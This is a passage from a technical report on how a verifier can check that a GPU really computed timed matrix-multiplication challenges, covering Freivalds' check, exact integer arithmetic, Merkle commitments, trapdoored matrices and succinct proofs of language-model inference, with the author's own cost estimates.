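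False alarms seem rare on healthy chips. Alpay and Başaran ran an RTX 5090 for 14 minutes at up to 80 °C, with sudden swings in electrical load, and checked 139,264 products. None failed, and the floor did not change.

### What a tolerance lets through

On the H200, a prover that did not know r could alter the output by about 0.1% in FP16 and 0.5% in FP8 and still pass. These figures are relative to the whole matrix, so an error confined to one entry can be far larger. At n = 32,768, with eight rounds and an FP16 tolerance of 6 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, a single entry could be wrong by about half the size of a typical entry, and each round would still miss it about two times in three. (This and the next calculation are the author's own.)

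The prover can save very little work with errors this small. Leaving out one of the 32,768 terms in every sum changes the product by about 0.55%, roughly nine times the tolerance. A tolerance set for a coarse format gives the prover more room to save time by computing in lower precision, so the verifier should set the tolerance for the format it requested. In one test, an FP8 product had a residual of 15.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, which exceeded the FP16 tolerance.

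### Integers that need no rounding

The verifier chooses the matrices, so it can avoid rounding by filling them with small integers. Tensor cores on many chips multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in a 32-bit integer accumulator. Each 8-bit integer is between −128 and 127, so the product of two has magnitude at most 16,384. A signed 32-bit integer goes up to 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, so no sum can overflow for n up to 131,071. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so an honest result is exactly AB.

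The verifier can then use Freivalds' check modulo a large prime. The check needs no tolerance for rounding, and its soundness error is the one derived earlier. The prime should exceed 2<sup>32</sup>, as 2<sup>61</sup> − 1 does. Two 32-bit integers always differ by less than 2<sup>32</sup>, so no wrong entry can then be off by a multiple of the prime. With 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, a prover could return an entry that was wrong by exactly that prime, and the check would treat the error as zero.

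Exact arithmetic may also help a verifier diagnose errors. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes SProbe, which checks 8-bit integer products on an H100 and uses an algebraic decoder to find and correct wrong entries. Knowing where the errors are could make it easier for a verifier to tell a flipped bit from a skipped block of work.

The speed of 8-bit integer arithmetic varies greatly between chips. NVIDIA rates the H100 at about twice as many 8-bit integer operations a second as 16-bit floating-point ones, so the example of size 32,768 would take at least 36 milliseconds instead of 71. For Blackwell, *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports measured tensor-core rates from 482 to 3,929 trillion operations a second, depending on the format. NVIDIA's specifications give the later Blackwell Ultra chips only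 a small fraction of the original Blackwell's 8-bit integer rate. An integer challenge on those chips would need a much looser deadline and would time a unit that AI work hardly uses.

### Integers in floating-point form

Small integers also work in the ordinary 16-bit floating-point units. FP16 represents every integer up to 2,048 exactly and BF16 every integer up to 256, and a 32-bit floating-point total is exact for integers up to 2<sup>24</sup>. If no entry is larger than m in size, no partial sum exceeds nm². The challenge is exact as long as

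nm² < 2<sup>24</sup>

For n = 8,192 this allows entries from −45 to 45, since 8,192 × 45² is about 16.6 million and 2<sup>24</sup> is about 16.8 million. For n = 32,768 the limit is 22.

This argument depends on the tensor core keeping 24 significant bits, and NVIDIA's tensor cores do not follow the usual floating-point standard for these formats. Khattak and Mikaitis tested eleven GPUs and compared their models with the hardware on up to ten million random inputs. For 16-bit inputs and 32-bit results, they found that the V100 keeps 23 binary places after the leading digit when it lines up the products, the Ampere and Ada generations keep 24, and Hopper and Blackwell keep 25. When every total is below 2<sup>24</sup>, 23 places reach down to the units digit, so truncation removes only zeros and the method works on all of these chips.

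This does not carry over to every 8-bit floating-point unit. The H100's native FP8 instructions keep only 13 binary places, so integers are exact only below 2<sup>14</sup>. At n = 8,192, this limits the matrix entries to −1, 0 or 1. Blackwell's FP8 units keep 25 binary places.

The prover must also return the result in 32 bits, because FP16 can represent every integer exactly only up to 2,048. With entries drawn uniformly from the integers −45 to 45 and n = 8,192, a typical entry of C has a magnitude of around 62,000 (author's calculation). The input entries fit in 8 bits, so the deadline must allow for a prover that switches to faster integer units.

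### Reproducing the rounding

A verifier that checks a real AI workload does not choose the numbers, so it cannot rely on integer challenges. It can instead try to make the rounding repeatable. RepOps, a software library from Gensyn, does this by prescribing one order of operations for every chip. Chips can still compute different entries of C in parallel, but they must add the terms within each entry one after another. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the other rules the library needs. Every chip must round after the multiplication and again after the addition, because some hardware fuses the two steps and rounds once. Every chip must also treat extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs do.

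How much the RepOps library slows computation depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Verde* (2025), which introduced RepOps, tested only 32-bit arithmetic. Large matrix products took about 35% longer than with NVIDIA's routines on a T4 and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090, while small products of size 256 took about three times as long. Donaghy and colleagues later trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model with RepOps and compared the library's speed with that of ordinary software on eight H100s. Reproducible BF16 training was 12.2 times slower and used 3.3% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate, compared with 40.5% for ordinary software. A version with 8-bit integer products was 6.8 times slower.

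RepOps' floating-point rules are poorly suited to a timed challenge because they appear to rule out tensor cores, which do not round after every multiplication and addition. The deadline would then mostly test the chip's general-purpose units. The integer version can use tensor cores because its sums are exact in any order.

Cankaya does not change the prover's software, but has the prover record what determined the rounding: the chip model, the exact model weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size (how many requests ran together). Recording the batch size adds one integer per pass through the model, so the overhead for the prover is almost zero. The verifier can then repeat the computation on identical hardware or emulate it on a CPU. Cankaya's emulator reproduced, bit for bit, the results of blocks of a small language model on four types of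 NVIDIA GPU, including 71 million intermediate values from one attention block. The emulator needed a catalogue of which routine NVIDIA's library uses for each matrix shape, and it does not cover some proprietary Hopper routines that the library occasionally uses for short inputs.

Hawkeye also replays tensor-core arithmetic on a CPU. Badash and colleagues reproduced the GPU results exactly for 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 blocks and for products of size 4,096. Replaying one product of size 4,096 took 41–53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, depending on the format and GPU. By this report's own scaling of those times, the H100's FP16 product would take nearly seven hours at n = 32,768, against a few seconds for Freivalds' check. In an alternative proposed here, the verifier could run Freivalds' check with a tolerance on the whole product and replay only a random sample of entries. At the same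 speed, replaying 3,200 entries would take about 70 milliseconds and would have a 96% chance of exposing a prover that had altered 0.1% of the entries. If the prover had altered only a handful, the sample would probably miss them.

Cankaya suggests using the rounding as a fingerprint of the hardware and software that did the work. For a bare matrix product, this fingerprint may not distinguish one chip model from another. Khattak and Mikaitis found the same 16-bit behaviour on the H100, H200 and B200, so a result that matches an H100's bit for bit could also have come from a B200 running the same routine.

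### One right answer or many

A tolerance allows a vast number of acceptable answers. At n = 32,768, a prover could compute C honestly in FP16 and then choose the last bit of every entry freely. This would roughly double the residual, to about 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, still below the tolerance of 6 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. The prover would have about a billion free bits, or 134 megabytes (author's estimate). Cankaya warns that free bits like these can carry secret messages in monitored traffic. Because many answers pass, two honest provers can also return different hashes, and a dishonest one can alter its answer to win a puzzle that depends on the hash.

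Bit-exact reproduction removes this freedom only if the verifier rejects any answer that differs by even one bit. RepOps then has one correct answer on all the hardware it supports, whereas Cankaya's method and Hawkeye have one for each combination of chip type and routine. Exact integer arithmetic has a single correct answer on any chip and in any order of addition, and the verifier can confirm it with Freivalds' check without extra work for the prover. The parties need only agree on how to encode the answer. For example, floating-point formats have both a positive and a negative zero, so the prover should convert its results to integers before hashing them.

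## What the prover sends back, and in what order

At n = 32,768 the product C has about 1.07 billion entries. At four bytes an entry it fills 4.3 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit link takes about 3.4 seconds to carry. An H100 at its peak rate could compute the whole matrix in 71 milliseconds. (Except where a source is named, the calculations and attacks in this section are the author's own.)

If the verifier stops the clock only when the last entry arrives, the transfer time hides the computation time. A prover can send the first entries while it computes the later ones, so a chip with only about a forty-eighth of an H100's speed could spread the multiplication over the 3.4-second transfer and finish at nearly the same moment as an H100. A faster link doesn't solve the problem, since the transfer would take 86 milliseconds even at 400 gigabits a second. Testing a thousand chips every hour would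 also keep a 10-gigabit link busy almost all the time.

In Monfared and colleagues' general protocol, the reply can be just a hash, but in their matrix puzzle the worker has to return the full product C.

### A short answer that skips the work

Freivalds' check uses C only to compute the vector Cr. The verifier might therefore send r along with the seed and ask for Cr alone. At eight bytes per entry, Cr takes up 262 kilobytes, which the same link carries in a fifth of a millisecond.

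The prover can then compute A(Br), as in the known-r attack described earlier, and return it without forming C. In the earlier attack, the prover passes off a wrong matrix as the product, but here the answer is correct because A(Br) equals (AB)r. The verifier therefore learns nothing about whether anyone computed AB. Dumas notes that certificates of this kind prove the correctness of a result, not of a computation.

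Withholding r until the prover reports that it has finished doesn't help by itself, because nothing ties the report to a matrix. The prover can send the report at any time and compute A(Br) once it receives r. A second, very short deadline for Cr would not expose this either. A prover that has C must read 4.3 gigabytes from memory to compute Cr, and a prover that has only A and B, at 16 bits an entry, must read two matrices of 2.1 gigabytes each. If the H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, both take about 1.3 milliseconds.

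Other simple summaries of C have the same weakness. For example, the prover can find the sum of all C's entries by adding up each column of A and each row of B, multiplying the two lists of totals term by term, and adding the results.

A cryptographic hash of C offers no such shortcut, because it depends on every bit of the matrix in a way that no one knows how to simplify. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, begin with a simple scheme. The prover adds random matrices, derived from a fresh seed, to two starting matrices, multiplies the sums and hashes the product. Finding the hash much sooner would require a faster way to multiply random matrices, and they assume that none exists. But their verifier checks the hash by repeating the multiplication.

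### Commit first, inspect afterwards

The prover can send a hash on time and the entries later, if the hash allows the verifier to check single pieces of C. A *commitment* is a short value that fixes data before the verifier reveals what it will inspect, and a *Merkle tree* is a way to commit to a large amount of data. The prover divides C into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and goes on until a single hash remains, called the root. To change a block without changing the root, the prover would have to break the hash function. The exchange then runs as follows:

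1. The verifier sends a fresh seed and starts the clock.
2. The prover expands the seed into A and B, computes C and builds the Merkle tree.
3. The prover sends the root, which is 32 bytes long, and the verifier stops the clock.
4. The verifier draws random positions in C and sends them to the prover.
5. For each position, the prover returns the block that contains it, together with the hashes that connect the block to the root.
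6. The verifier recomputes the root from each block, and recomputes the chosen entry from one row of A and one column of B.

Only the first three steps count towards the deadline. Several certificates that Dumas describes follow the same order of commitment, challenge and response. The order matters because a prover that knew the positions before sending the root could compute only those entries. If the connection fails after step 4, the verifier should ask for the same positions again, because new positions would give a cheating prover a second chance.

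Block size affects the timing because the prover must finish hashing before the deadline. SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes data in steps of 64 bytes. With one entry per block, the tree would take about 3.2 billion steps. Assuming a round figure of ten billion steps a second, a GPU would take 0.32 seconds, more than four times as long as the multiplication. With blocks of 32 × 32 entries, the tree takes about 70 million steps, or seven milliseconds, and the chip can do much of this on its general-purpose units while the tensor cores are still multiplying. Each opening then consists of a 4,096-byte block and 20 hashes, which total less than five kilobytes.

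### How many entries to inspect

Suppose a fraction f of the committed entries is wrong or missing. One random opening misses them with probability 1 − f, and k independent openings all miss them with probability

(1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

For f = 10% and k = 44 this is 0.9<sup>44</sup>, or 0.97%, so the verifier catches the prover with about 99% probability. To catch a smaller fraction with the same probability, the verifier needs proportionally more openings, such as 459 for f = 1%. These numbers don't depend on the size of the matrix.

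To check 44 entries, the verifier generates only 44 rows of A and 44 columns of B, about 2.9 million numbers, and performs about as many operations. Five rounds of Freivalds' check take about 11,000 times as many operations. The verifier also doesn't have to expand the seed into two full matrices if the pseudorandom procedure can produce any entry directly from the seed and the entry's position.

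The table shows what a prover with an H100 gains by leaving out part of C, if it computes each entry separately and so saves time in proportion to the number of entries it leaves out.

| Entries left out | Time saved | Chance of passing 44 openings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 ms | 64% |
| 5% | 3.6 ms | 10% |
| 10% | 7.1 ms | 1% |
| 20% | 14 ms | 0.005% |
| 50% | 36 ms | 6 in 100 trillion |

A prover that leaves out 1% of the entries will usually pass, but it saves less than a millisecond, which the verifier could hardly measure over a network. A chip with half the required speed would have to leave out half the entries and would almost certainly fail. To bound the time, the verifier therefore needs to know only that the prover had computed nearly all of C when it sent the root. A prover with more than a 1% chance of passing had more than 90% of the entries right, which takes an H100 at least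 64 milliseconds by the schoolbook method. Repeated challenges tighten this bound, since a prover that leaves out 1% every time has only a 1.2% chance of passing all ten of ten challenges.

With exact integers, an entry counts as wrong if the prover leaves out even one of its 32,768 terms, so the prover can't save time by computing every entry slightly less accurately. With floating-point numbers, the verifier has to allow each entry a tolerance, so the prover can save some time this way.

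Spot checks are also less likely to reject an honest prover because of a hardware fault. If a fault flips one bit in C, 44 random openings will almost never include the damaged entry, so the chip passes. Freivalds' check would very probably reject the same answer, and the verifier would then have to find out whether the cause was a fault or cheating.

The small number of openings is safe only if the verifier chooses the positions. If the prover derived them from a hash of the root, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, it could again retry in private, and each try would require only changing one entry and recomputing the 20 hashes above that block. With a 1% chance of passing, it would need about a hundred tries. The verifier would need 658 openings to push the chance of passing below 2<sup>−100</sup> for a prover that leaves out 10%.

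### If every entry matters

No practical number of random openings will find a single wrong entry among a billion. A verifier that needs the product to be correct, or wants to detect faulty chips, can run Freivalds' check on the committed matrix. Besides the root and the vector Cr, it must know that the vector was computed from the committed matrix, because the prover could have committed to an arbitrary matrix and then computed A(Br).

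The simplest way is to fetch all of C after the clock has stopped, which means the prover has to store C until then or recompute it. The verifier waits 3.4 seconds for the data, hashes it to confirm that it matches the root, expands the seed into A and B, draws r and runs the check. This gives a guarantee about every entry without affecting the timing, so a verifier might do it for an occasional challenge and rely on spot checks for the rest. Alternatively, the prover can supply a short proof that the vector equals Cr for the committed C, using the proof systems in the next section.

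### Comparing hashes with a trusted chip

The verifier needs no openings if it already knows the right hash. It can compute the products for a list of secret seeds on an accelerator it trusts, and store each seed with the hash of its product. Each challenge then uses up one seed, and the verifier only has to compare 32 bytes. This requires a challenge with exactly one right answer, such as the integer products described earlier.

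The verifier now does as much arithmetic as the prover, but each challenge occupies a chip for only 71 milliseconds. If every chip faces one challenge an hour, a single trusted H100 running at its peak rate could prepare answers for about 50,000 chips. The verifier then repeats at most about 0.02 seconds of each chip's work per 1,000 seconds, which takes far less compute than repeating everything the chip does. However, the verifier must own an accelerator of comparable speed and trust its results.

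Each chip needs its own seed. If a thousand chips received the same seed, one of them could compute the product and pass the hash to the others.

The stored list is the weak point, because anyone who steals it can answer every challenge immediately without an accelerator. The verifier can avoid this by drawing the seed when it issues the challenge and computing the product after the reply arrives, which takes the same amount of computation. Preparing answers in advance makes sense mainly when the verdict must be immediate, or when the server that sends the challenges has no connection to the trusted chip.

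### Matrices with a secret shortcut

The verifier can use *trapdoored matrices* to compute the product itself with less work than the prover. *Improving Algorithmic Efficiency using Cryptography* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2025) and *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server* (Braverman and Newman, 2025) introduced these matrices independently. A trapdoored matrix looks uniformly random to anyone without the secret key, but the key holder can multiply it by a vector in far fewer than the usual 2n² operations.

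Vaikuntanathan and Zamir wanted to speed up algorithms that use random matrices, while Braverman and Newman wanted a weak client to be able to have a server multiply private matrices. Neither pair had hardware tests in mind. In Braverman and Newman's scheme, the client hides its data by adding trapdoored matrices and later removes their effect from the result. It can also catch a cheating server by adding rows or columns of zeros, which the server can't recognise once the data is hidden. The client knows what the product should contain in those places, so it can check them. These positions are chosen in secret from the start, whereas a Merkle tree lets the verifier choose positions after the prover has committed to its result.

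One construction adds a low-rank matrix and a sparse one:

M = UV + E

The matrix M equals UV + E, where U is a random n × k matrix, V is a random k × n matrix, and E is zero except in a small random fraction p of its entries. The key holder computes Mx as U(Vx) + Ex, which takes about 4nk + 2pn² operations. Yu and Zhang explain the choice of k in *Trapdoored Matrices* (2026), notes from a lecture by Vaikuntanathan at MIT. A larger k increases the first term but allows a smaller p, roughly 1/k, which reduces the second. The two terms balance when k is near √n, giving a total of about n<sup>1.5</sup> operations. If U and V are themselves built from trapdoored blocks, the total falls to n<sup>1+ε</sup> for any constant ε above zero. To multiply M by a whole matrix, the key holder repeats the computation for each column.

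The disguise depends on the *learning parity with noise* assumption. Each column of UV is a combination of the columns of U with secret coefficients, and E adds errors in a few random places. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell UV + E from random numbers, even if they know U. This assumption weakens quickly if the errors are too rare. Braverman and Newman warn that once pk falls to about 1, an attacker can pick k positions at random, hope they contain no errors, and solve for the coefficients by Gaussian elimination.

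This limits the saving at practical sizes. The chance that k positions are free of errors is about e<sup>−pk</sup>, so an attacker needs about 2<sup>80</sup> attempts when pk is 55. With that value and n = 32,768, the best k is about 950, and the key holder needs 8.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations for the whole product, only about nine times fewer than the prover's 7.0 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Building U and V from trapdoored blocks raises the factor to about twelve, compared with 2,200 for Freivalds' check. The security proof doesn't cover smaller parameters, though they may be safe because an attacker who sees only M has less to work with than the assumption allows.

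### A trapdoored challenge

In a timed challenge, the verifier would have to send the trapdoored matrix in full. It can't send a seed for M, because the seed would give away U, V and E. As *Trapdoored Clifford Operators and Applications* (2026) points out, the trapdoor is itself a short description of the matrix. M therefore has to travel before the clock starts, and only the other matrix can come from a fresh seed. The exchange might look like this:

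1. Well before any challenge, the verifier generates M modulo the prime 251 and sends it to the prover. Each entry fits in one byte, so M fills 1.1 gigabytes.
2. At an unpredictable time, the verifier sends a seed for a second matrix B and starts the clock.
3. The prover computes MB on its 8-bit integer units, reduces every entry modulo 251, and returns a hash of the result.
4. The verifier computes the same matrix with the key, hashes it and compares.

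The reduction in step 3 is necessary because the shortcut works only modulo the prime. The prover's integer sums are still exact, so there is only one right answer. Floating-point matrices would be harder to use. For real numbers, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir multiply a long series of random rotations and rely on a separate conjecture that the result looks random after n·polylog(n) steps. The prover and verifier would also round differently, so their hashes would not match.

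The exchange bounds the prover's time only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the prover can't tell M from a random matrix. If it could multiply by M noticeably faster than by a random matrix, it could tell them apart by timing the multiplication. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir use this argument to show that algorithms still work when a trapdoored matrix replaces a random one, and it applies here too. They are also reassured that the algorithms they speed up aren't designed to look for the trapdoor. A smuggler or a hostile state would look for it, with weeks to study M between challenges, and finding it would cut the operations in each multiplication by a factor of about nine.

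The second assumption is that seeing M early doesn't help the prover much in multiplying it by a new B. Komargodski and colleagues let a dishonest prover do any feasible amount of preparation before the seed appears, but in their scheme the seed randomises both matrices. Here M stays fixed, possibly for months. I know of no method that would give the prover a large gain, but a verifier would be relying on the lack of a known method rather than on a standard assumption. The verifier could limit the risk by replacing M often, though each replacement would take another 1.1 gigabytes.

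The exchange would probably work, but it offers little advantage at this size. The verifier would need about 14 minutes on a processor core that sustains ten billion operations a second, compared with less than a second for 44 openings. The benefits are that the prover sends one short message and the hash covers every entry, but a verifier with a trusted accelerator gets both in 71 milliseconds. The exchange is therefore useful only when the verifier has ordinary processors, plenty of time, and no way to question the prover again after the reply. Monfared and colleagues, who cite both constructions, chose ordinary matrices and Freivalds' check for simplicity.

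Better constructions could change this. *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (2026) builds a matrix from T steps, each of which adds a multiple of one coordinate to another, so the key holder can multiply the matrix by a vector in at most 2T operations. If n log₂ n steps were enough to hide the structure, the verifier could compute the whole product in about 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations, the same number as five rounds of Freivalds' check. It is still a conjecture that the matrix looks random after so few steps, and numbers from a large field may not fit the 8-bit units that make the prover's side fast.

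## Interactive and succinct proofs for larger workloads

A challenge need not be a single matrix product. The verifier could ask for a chain of products, each using the result of the one before, or for a whole pass through a language model. Freivalds' check would then need every intermediate matrix. For a chain of ten products at n = 32,768, with four bytes an entry, the verifier would have to fetch 43 gigabytes. An *interactive proof* lets the prover keep these matrices. The two parties exchange a series of short messages, and the verifier accepts a false result only with a tiny probability. A *succinct proof* packs such an exchange into one message that is much shorter and faster to check than the computation. (Except where a source is named, the calculations in this section are the author's own.)

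### The sum-check protocol for one product

*Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives an interactive proof for a matrix product. The proof uses the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier confirm a sum of many terms without adding them up.

The protocol first turns each matrix into a polynomial. If the rows and columns of a 2 × 2 matrix are numbered 0 and 1, exactly one polynomial in x and y, with no squares or higher powers, equals the entry in row x and column y at all four positions. For the matrices used earlier, with A = (1, 2; 3, 4), B = (5, 6; 7, 8) and C = (19, 22; 43, 50), the polynomials are

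A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y

C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

Setting x = 1 and y = 0 in the first gives 3, the lower-left entry of A. The polynomials also have values at points such as x = 3 that correspond to no entry. The rule for multiplying matrices holds at those points too:

C(x, y) = A(x, 0)B(0, y) + A(x, 1)B(1, y)

With arithmetic modulo the prime 101, the exchange runs as follows:

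1. The prover sends C. The verifier picks a random point, say x = 3 and y = 5, and computes C(3, 5) = 166, which is 65 modulo 101.
2. The prover sends the polynomial g(z) = A(3, z)B(z, 5), which is (7 + z)(10 + 2z) = 70 + 24z + 2z².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals 65. The two values are 70 and 96, which add up to 166, so the check passes.
4. The verifier picks a random z, say 4, and computes g(4) = 198, or 97 modulo 101.
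5. The verifier computes A(3, 4) = 11 and B(4, 5) = 18 from its own matrices and confirms that their product is also 97.

Suppose the prover returns a matrix with 51 in place of 50. This adds xy to the polynomial for C, so the verifier computes 80 in step 1 instead of 65. The true g now fails step 3, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 27 + 24z + 2z². It passes step 3, but at z = 4 it gives 54 instead of 97, so the verifier rejects it in step 5. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of z, so a false polynomial passes step 5 with probability at most 2/101. The verifier also misses the error if x or y is 0, because the value in step 1 is then unchanged. The probability of this is just under 2/101.

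For larger matrices, the parties write each row and column number in binary and give each bit its own variable. At n = 32,768 a row number has 15 bits, so the sum runs over 15 variables, z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>15</sub>, and each round removes one of them. In the first round, the prover adds up the terms for all values of the other 14 bits and sends the result, which is a quadratic in z<sub>1</sub>. The verifier checks that the quadratic's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. It then replaces z<sub>1</sub> with a random number, and the quadratic's value there becomes the claimed total for the next round. After 15 rounds no variables remain, and the verifier evaluates A and B at one point each.

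The prover sends three eight-byte numbers each round, for a total of 360 bytes. Lecture slides from Georgetown University give a figure of 264 bytes for n = 1,024. The soundness error is at most 60/p, which is about 2<sup>−55</sup> for the prime 2<sup>61</sup> − 1.

### What each side computes

Thaler proved that the prover can use any multiplication algorithm and needs only about n² more operations for the proof. Once the verifier has fixed x and y, the values A(x, z) for each index z form a vector that is a weighted sum of the rows of A, and the values B(z, y) form a weighted sum of the columns of B. The rounds use only these two vectors, so nearly all the extra work goes into computing them. In Thaler's experiments, multiplying two matrices of size 2,048 took 18.23 seconds with ordinary integers, and the proof added 0.13 seconds. An H100 would mainly have to read A and B once more, which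 takes about 1.3 milliseconds at n = 32,768.

The verifier still has to evaluate all three polynomials at a random point, and each value depends on every entry of its matrix. This takes about 6n² operations, as many as one round of Freivalds' check. The similarity is no accident. If u and v are the vectors of weights for the rows and columns, the protocol checks that

u<sup>T</sup>Cv = (u<sup>T</sup>A)(Bv)

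which is Freivalds' check with a random vector on each side. For a single product, then, the verifier gains nothing over Freivalds' check. It also still has to expand the seed into A and B. A matrix defined by a simple formula could spare the verifier this work, because the verifier might evaluate its polynomial directly from the formula, but the prover might also find a faster way to multiply such a matrix.

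### Chains and layers

The protocol becomes more useful than Freivalds' check when the verifier doesn't need to see the product. Suppose the prover multiplies A<sub>1</sub> by A<sub>2</sub>, the result by A<sub>3</sub>, and so on. Sum-check on the last product leaves the verifier with two claims, one about the last input matrix and one about the previous product. The verifier can check the first by itself. The parties run the protocol again on the second, and repeat this until only claims about input matrices remain. For ten products at n = 32,768, the prover sends only the final result and 3.6 kilobytes of protocol messages.

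The entries in such a chain would soon become too large for the chip's 8-bit or 16-bit formats, so the prover has to shrink them after every product. If it reduces them modulo a small prime such as 251, and the proof uses the same arithmetic, the reduction needs no proof. The verifier would draw its random numbers from a larger field that contains the integers modulo 251, because drawing from only 251 values would make the soundness error far too high.

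Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced the general method, called GKR after them, in 2008. It covers any computation arranged as layers of additions and multiplications. The protocol starts from a claim about the output and uses sum-check to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches the inputs. It needs no cryptographic assumption, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can cheat only by luck.

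Early versions were slow for the prover. In *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs*, Thaler, Roberts and colleagues (2012) ran GKR on a GPU and needed 39.6 seconds to prove a matrix product of size 256. Plain multiplication took 0.08 seconds on an ordinary processor, so the proof took about 500 times as long. The prover had to store all 42.3 million additions and multiplications of the layered computation, and larger matrices didn't fit in the GPU's six gigabytes of memory. Thaler and colleagues expected the ratio to fall below 100 for larger matrices, because plain multiplication was unusually fast at size 256, where the matrices fit in the processor's cache. Thaler's 2013 protocol avoids most of the prover's extra work because the prover never has to write out the individual multiplications.

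### Committing to the data

GKR requires the verifier to read all the inputs. For a language model, these include the weights, which number in the billions and may be secret. In a succinct proof, the prover instead commits to the weights and intermediate values, and proves what each committed polynomial equals at the random point where sum-check ends. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random choices, so the prover can send the whole proof in one message.

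A prover can't prove such a value by opening a few entries of a plain Merkle tree, because the value depends on every entry. Hash-based systems, such as the scheme of Merbaum and colleagues, therefore first encode the data with an error-correcting code, which spreads any difference over many entries. A few hundred random openings are then enough to catch a prover that deviates from the code or gives a false value.

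In principle, this lets a prover show that a whole committed product C is correct without sending it, but the encoding would have to happen before the deadline. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving runs of language models and gives its encoder's speed on an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card. At that speed, encoding the billion entries of C at n = 32,768 would take about 30 milliseconds, and hashing the result at ten billion steps a second would take another 13. The 8-bit multiplication takes an H100 at least 36 milliseconds. Encoding and hashing would thus more than double the time the verifier measures, to avoid a transfer that takes 3.4 seconds after the clock has stopped.

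Delegating the seed expansion to the prover would be even worse. In Solberg's system, proving one step of the hash function BLAKE3 takes at best 1.3 microseconds. Generating A and B at one byte per entry takes about 34 million such steps, so the proof would take around 44 seconds, over a thousand times as long as the multiplication.

### Why softmax costs more than multiplication

A language model also contains steps that are not matrix products. Softmax, for example, replaces each number in a list with its exponential and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Such steps are a small share of an AI chip's arithmetic, but proving that they were done correctly takes a lot of computation.

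Proofs work in a finite field, where the basic operations are addition and multiplication. Exponentials, rounding and finding the larger of two numbers cannot be written as short polynomials. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the usual solution, in which the parties agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The prover has to do separate work for each lookup, whereas sum-check lets it prove the n³ multiplications in a matrix product with about n² operations.

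By Solberg's figures, a pass of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, over 4,096 tokens takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> multiplications by the weights. The prover commits to 1.17 × 10<sup>11</sup> numbers and performs 1.08 × 10<sup>11</sup> lookups, so the number of multiplications is more than a thousand times either count. Many of the lookups check that numbers stay within range, since Solberg's system works modulo a 31-bit prime and would otherwise miss errors that are multiples of that prime. Softmax becomes a larger part of the work as prompts grow, because every token has a score for each earlier token. Its proof took 0.12 seconds per layer at 4,096 tokens and 1.25 seconds at 16,384 tokens.

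Matrix products lose this advantage in systems that write out each multiplication as a constraint. In *NanoZK* (2026), proving time for attention grows with the model's width because attention's matrix products add constraints. Proving the other main part of each layer takes about 6.3 seconds at all widths from 64 to 768, but only because that circuit has a fixed size and small models leave part of it unused.

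In some systems, such as that of Merbaum and colleagues, the verifier avoids the problem by computing the non-linear steps itself and delegating only the multiplications, but it then has to follow the whole computation.

### Measured costs

Proving a language model's computation has become much faster since 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for zkLLM, a 2024 system that uses sum-check and lookups. The table lists these alongside Solberg's results for Sable on a single RTX PRO 6000. The last model in the table is a mixture of experts that uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token.

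| System | Model and length | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, one run | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B, 4,096 tokens | 122 s | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106 MiB | 20 s |

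For Qwen2.5-32B, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg's verifier used one processor core. A core that sustains ten billion operations a second would need over seven hours to repeat the pass over 4,096 tokens, about 1,400 times as long as checking the proof. This ratio is of the same order of magnitude as the factor of 2,200 for five rounds of Freivalds' check at n = 32,768, but Freivalds' check adds no work for the prover.

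The largest model in these results is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that proves which model produced a response, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100, in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens each, so a batch takes almost four minutes. The proof for each request is 18.8 megabytes and hides the weights, which Sable's proofs do not. By default, FlashProve checks only one output token per window, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times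 inference.

Exact proofs also change the computation. Sable proves an integer version of each model, in which every rounding step follows fixed rules. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version and the ordinary 16-bit model had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. A challenge built on Sable would therefore run a somewhat different workload from the one the chip normally serves.

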